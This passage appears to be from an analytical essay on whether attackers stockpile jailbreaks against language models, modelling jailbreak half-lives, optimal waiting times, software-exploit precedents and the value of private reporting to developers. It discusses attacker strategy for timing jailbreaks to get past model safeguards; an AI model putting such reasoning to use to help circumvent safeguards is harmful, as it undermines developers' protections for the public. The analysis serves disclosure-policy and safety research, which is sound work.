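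The more stockpiles overlap, the more of them a single report destroys. The software figures suggest that reporting one flaw would seldom deprive another group of its exploit. Ablon and Bogart note that some people see this as a reason for governments to keep flaws secret. If flaws are plentiful, fixing one protects customers only a little, and if they are very hard to find, an adversary is unlikely to have the same one. Others reply that any chance of overlap is too much when the possible harm is severe.

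This argument for secrecy is weaker for jailbreaks. A government may want to keep a software flaw for spying, but an independent researcher usually gives up no such use by reporting a jailbreak. A fix can also block more than the reported prompt, as it did in the experiments by Peng and colleagues, so a report could disable similar jailbreaks that have been stockpiled.

### Whether the model's assumptions hold

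The numbers assume that each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value. If value doubled along with capability, the expected value would be 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h), and an attacker would use the jailbreak immediately if its half-life was below 3.6 months and otherwise wait indefinitely. That is plainly unrealistic, but it shows how much the best wait depends on how value grows. If value levels off, as it might for phishing emails that current models already write well, there is little reason to wait. The assumption could be wrong in either direction, as the post acknowledges. METR's measure is also based mostly on software tasks, so it is a better guide to hacking than to biological weapons.

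The formula assumes that today's model is worth as much to an attacker as one doubling's worth of progress. For an attacker who can do almost nothing useful with today's models, the best wait at a half-life of six months rises from 5.1 to about 8.7 months. This supports another suggestion in the post, that some skilled groups haven't begun jailbreaking because the models aren't yet good enough for their purposes.

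Saving a jailbreak for later also takes patience. A criminal who needs money, fears arrest or expects a rival to act first will value a success today more than one next year. If those worries halve the value of a future success every six months, a jailbreak with a six-month half-life is worth saving for only about three weeks. Waiting is risky even for a patient attacker, because by the best time to use that jailbreak there is a 44% chance that it no longer works.

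The post's author thinks it "reasonably likely" that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks. Software exploits offer a precedent. One exploit development group told Ablon and Bogart that about half its exploits went unused, and some buyers paid developers to hold exploits for later. However, nobody has publicly documented a stockpile of jailbreaks, and the attackers described in public reports have mostly been in a hurry. One of them, the hacker Trim, gave his techniques away on a forum to build a reputation.

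That is weak evidence against stockpiling, because patient attackers would leave no trace. But stockpiling is also hard to confirm, since strong safeguards could equally explain the lack of visible attacks. The release of a much more capable model would be a better test. If attackers had been saving jailbreaks for it, developers should see several effective, unfamiliar techniques too soon after launch for anyone to have developed them from scratch.

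The half-life of a secret jailbreak is also unknown. Forum users complained that working jailbreaks lasted between a few days and a week, which is far too short to make waiting worthwhile, but those were circulating among many people. A private one could last much longer. Using the five-year median for software exploits would give a best wait of about seven years, but the formula is too simple to apply over that long a period. Developers replace their models several times a year, and any replacement might break a saved jailbreak by accident. Similarly, 21 of BUSBY's 207 exploits stopped working on current versions after programmers revised the code for other reasons.

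Saved jailbreaks probably won't stop working just because models become more capable, since Davies attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to companies' targeted investment. They should therefore stop working sooner on models from companies that invest heavily in safeguards than on other models. An attacker would benefit most from saving jailbreaks for models whose developers rarely fix vulnerabilities.

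The case for private reporting also depends on repairs. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but if a company ignores the warning, the half-life does not shorten and the stockpiles keep their value. Publishing the technique would then give it to more attackers, and would reduce the stockpiles' value only if public pressure led the company to fix it.
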